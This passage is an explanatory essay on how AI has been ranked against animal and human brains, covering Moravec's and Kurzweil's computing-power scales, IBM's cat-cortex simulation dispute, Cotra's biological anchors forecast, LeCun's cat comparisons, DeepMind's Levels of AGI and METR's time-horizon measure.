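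Language models are harder still to place. GPT-3 ranks a little above the mouse at one word a second, at the monkey level at 15, and at the human level at about 290, yet it writes the same text at every speed. Newer models that prove theorems may work on a problem for hours, in many copies at once, so their rank depends on how much their owners choose to spend on computing. Their behaviour doesn't settle their rank either, because they reason better than most people but can't pick up objects, and no animal has that combination.

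### Kurzweil's labels

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the animal labels to a much larger audience. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) include a chart of how much computing $1,000 buys, with levels marked for an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. Kurzweil knew Moravec's work well, and his website republished Moravec's December 2000 essay in March 2001.

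Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, worked out the human level from connections between neurons instead of from the retina:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

That is 20 billion MIPS, or 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy "one Human Brain capability" around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy "one Human Race capability", equivalent to ten billion brains.

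Capability here means calculations per second. Later in the same essay Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and he expected the software to come largely from scanning brains and copying their design. His argument distinguished hardware from intelligence, but his labels did not. Labels like these spread much more widely than the argument does. In February 2011 *Time* magazine printed a version of the chart on which computers would surpass the brainpower of a mouse in 2015 and of a human in 2023.

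Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too early. A $1,000 graphics card from 2025 has roughly 1/360 of the speed he estimated for the human brain. He was counting on special circuits that would do neural-network calculations at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. Even if the card's speed is multiplied by 100 to allow for this, it is still about four times too slow.

Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, judges the chart far more harshly. He calculates that it was already "off by at least 23 years", starting from the insect label. He must be reading the label as a claim about what machines can do, because by Moravec's count cheap computers had an insect's processing power in the early 1990s. Piekniewski also complains that defenders of the chart offer to move the labels slightly left or right, while hardly anyone asks whether brains belong on it at all. That complaint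 is fair, because the chart plots computing speed but uses labels that refer to abilities.

### IBM's cat

In November 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than the team estimated for a real cat. The simulation ran on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, and took 100 to 1,000 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Many news reports described it as a simulation of a cat's brain, or as a computer as smart as a cat.

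Within days, Henry Markram, who ran a rival project at the Swiss university EPFL, sent IBM's chief technology officer an open letter calling the announcement a "hoax". He wrote that the simulation didn't come close to the complexity of an ant's brain. IBM's simulation treated each neuron as a single point, whereas his own project modelled each neuron's branches and the channels in its membrane.

Modha's team had counted neurons and synapses, while Markram was judging biological detail. Neither was comparing behaviour, since the simulated cortex had no body and was not given tasks such as catching prey. Moravec's scale rates a cat's brain, which weighs about 30 grams, at 1.5 million MIPS. Dawn could do about 500 trillion calculations a second, five times his figure for a person. The same machine therefore ranked with a cat by its simulated neurons and synapses, above a human by its speed and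 below an ant by Markram's standard.

Markram was right that the label misled people, though he wasn't a cautious judge himself. In July 2009 he had said at a TED conference that a human brain could be built within ten years.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, her term for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, is the most careful attempt to derive a date from the brain's computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, she took that power to be 10¹⁵ calculations a second and multiplied it by ten because she expected AI programs to use computing somewhat less efficiently than brains do. She then estimated how much computing it would take to train a program of that size.

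She made six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Calculations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| The genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is how long it takes to learn whether a program did well, which might be minutes for one task and years for another. The genome anchor treats the information in human DNA as what training has to find. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent of her probability to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

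At 2020 prices, 10³³ calculations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, about twenty times all the money in the world by Astral Codex Ten's estimate. Cotra assumed that computing would get cheaper, that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. The forecast date is when that budget can cover the falling cost, which gave her a median of 2052.

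This is still a hardware scale, but it includes an allowance for software and a price. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra used, was equally careful. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report qualifies his figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He did not conclude that Fugaku was superhuman, although it was already about 400 times faster than that.

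The animal comparisons in Cotra's report are weaker. To check the tenfold allowance, she compared existing programs with animals of similar computing power, and judged the StarCraft program AlphaStar about as impressive as a honeybee. The response on Astral Codex Ten was "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" Bees and AlphaStar share no task, so the comparison can only be about general intelligence, which nobody could measure in either.

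In August 2022 Cotra brought her median date forward to about 2040. Her least accurate assumption was probably the one about software. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of more than 30,000 in ten years, compared with about 16 if it halves every two and a half years. That difference matters far more than whether the brain does 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

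Forecasters have largely stopped basing their estimates on the brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI would take off still used a training requirement much like Cotra's. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, relied instead on measurements of what AI systems could already do. By 2026 Cotra herself was co-writing METR's analyses of trends in AI models.

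### Rats, cats and Einstein

Other researchers compare AI to animals without measuring computing power. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, told The Verge in October 2017 that in general intelligence "we're not even close to a rat". In May 2024 he wrote that before worrying about controlling superhuman AI, people needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". His comparisons were based on what cats and rats can do, such as understand the physical world and plan their actions in it.

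LeCun has also compared hardware. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he multiplied a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000 synapses each to get 1.6 trillion, and said the largest language models had about as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," he said, and asked why the models weren't as smart as one. That question makes sense only if size and intelligence are separate measurements, and Moravec's shorter phrases don't distinguish between them.

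LeCun's version treats a cat's abilities as a minimum that any smarter system must have. A model that proves theorems but can't jump onto a shelf ranks below a cat by that standard, but far above one if proofs count. So "smarter than a cat" has no settled meaning for a machine that is better than a cat at some things and worse at others.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) examines forecasts in which AI reaches a mouse's level in 2020, a chimpanzee's in 2030, an ordinary person's in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. It describes an argument against this even spacing, which is that people differ far less from one another than a mouse differs from a person. On this view, AI might pass the ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The essay's author once found this convincing and thought Go supported it. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start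 to beat an 11-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on level terms, but one did so within months.

Moravec gave every human brain the same 100 million MIPS, so his figures can't separate Einstein from anyone else. A timeline that puts Einstein above an ordinary person ranks intelligence rather than computing power, even though it keeps his animal names. Chess is evidence against the idea that machines will rise quickly from ordinary ability to Einstein's level, since programs took about forty years to get from beginner to world champion.

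### Grading what a machine does

In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grades with no animals in them, in a paper called *Levels of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The version they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 used the same grades:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0 | No AI |
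| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3, Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The paper also classes each system as narrow or general, which helps with two of the hard cases. An idle desktop is at level 0 whatever its speed, and Deep Blue is a narrow virtuoso. The paper rated ChatGPT as general but only emerging. The grades leave out physical tasks, though, so a system that couldn't tidy a room could still reach the top grade. Moravec's lizard robot, which would do little besides housework, would not count as general.

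METR's time horizon is a narrower measure and gives a number. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A faster computer raises a model's score only if it helps the model finish more of the tasks.

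A time horizon can also be projected. At that pace, 27 hours would become a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or by autumn 2028. But METR can make this projection only because it already has models to test, starting with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that managed tasks of about two seconds. *Levels of AGI* doesn't specify how far a competent system is from an expert one, so its grades don't allow even this kind of projection.

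A scale based on hardware can be used before there is any machine to test. In the mid-1970s, robots could do too little for anyone to plot a trend in their abilities, but Moravec could still use the price of transistors to estimate when someone might be able to afford as much computing power as a brain.
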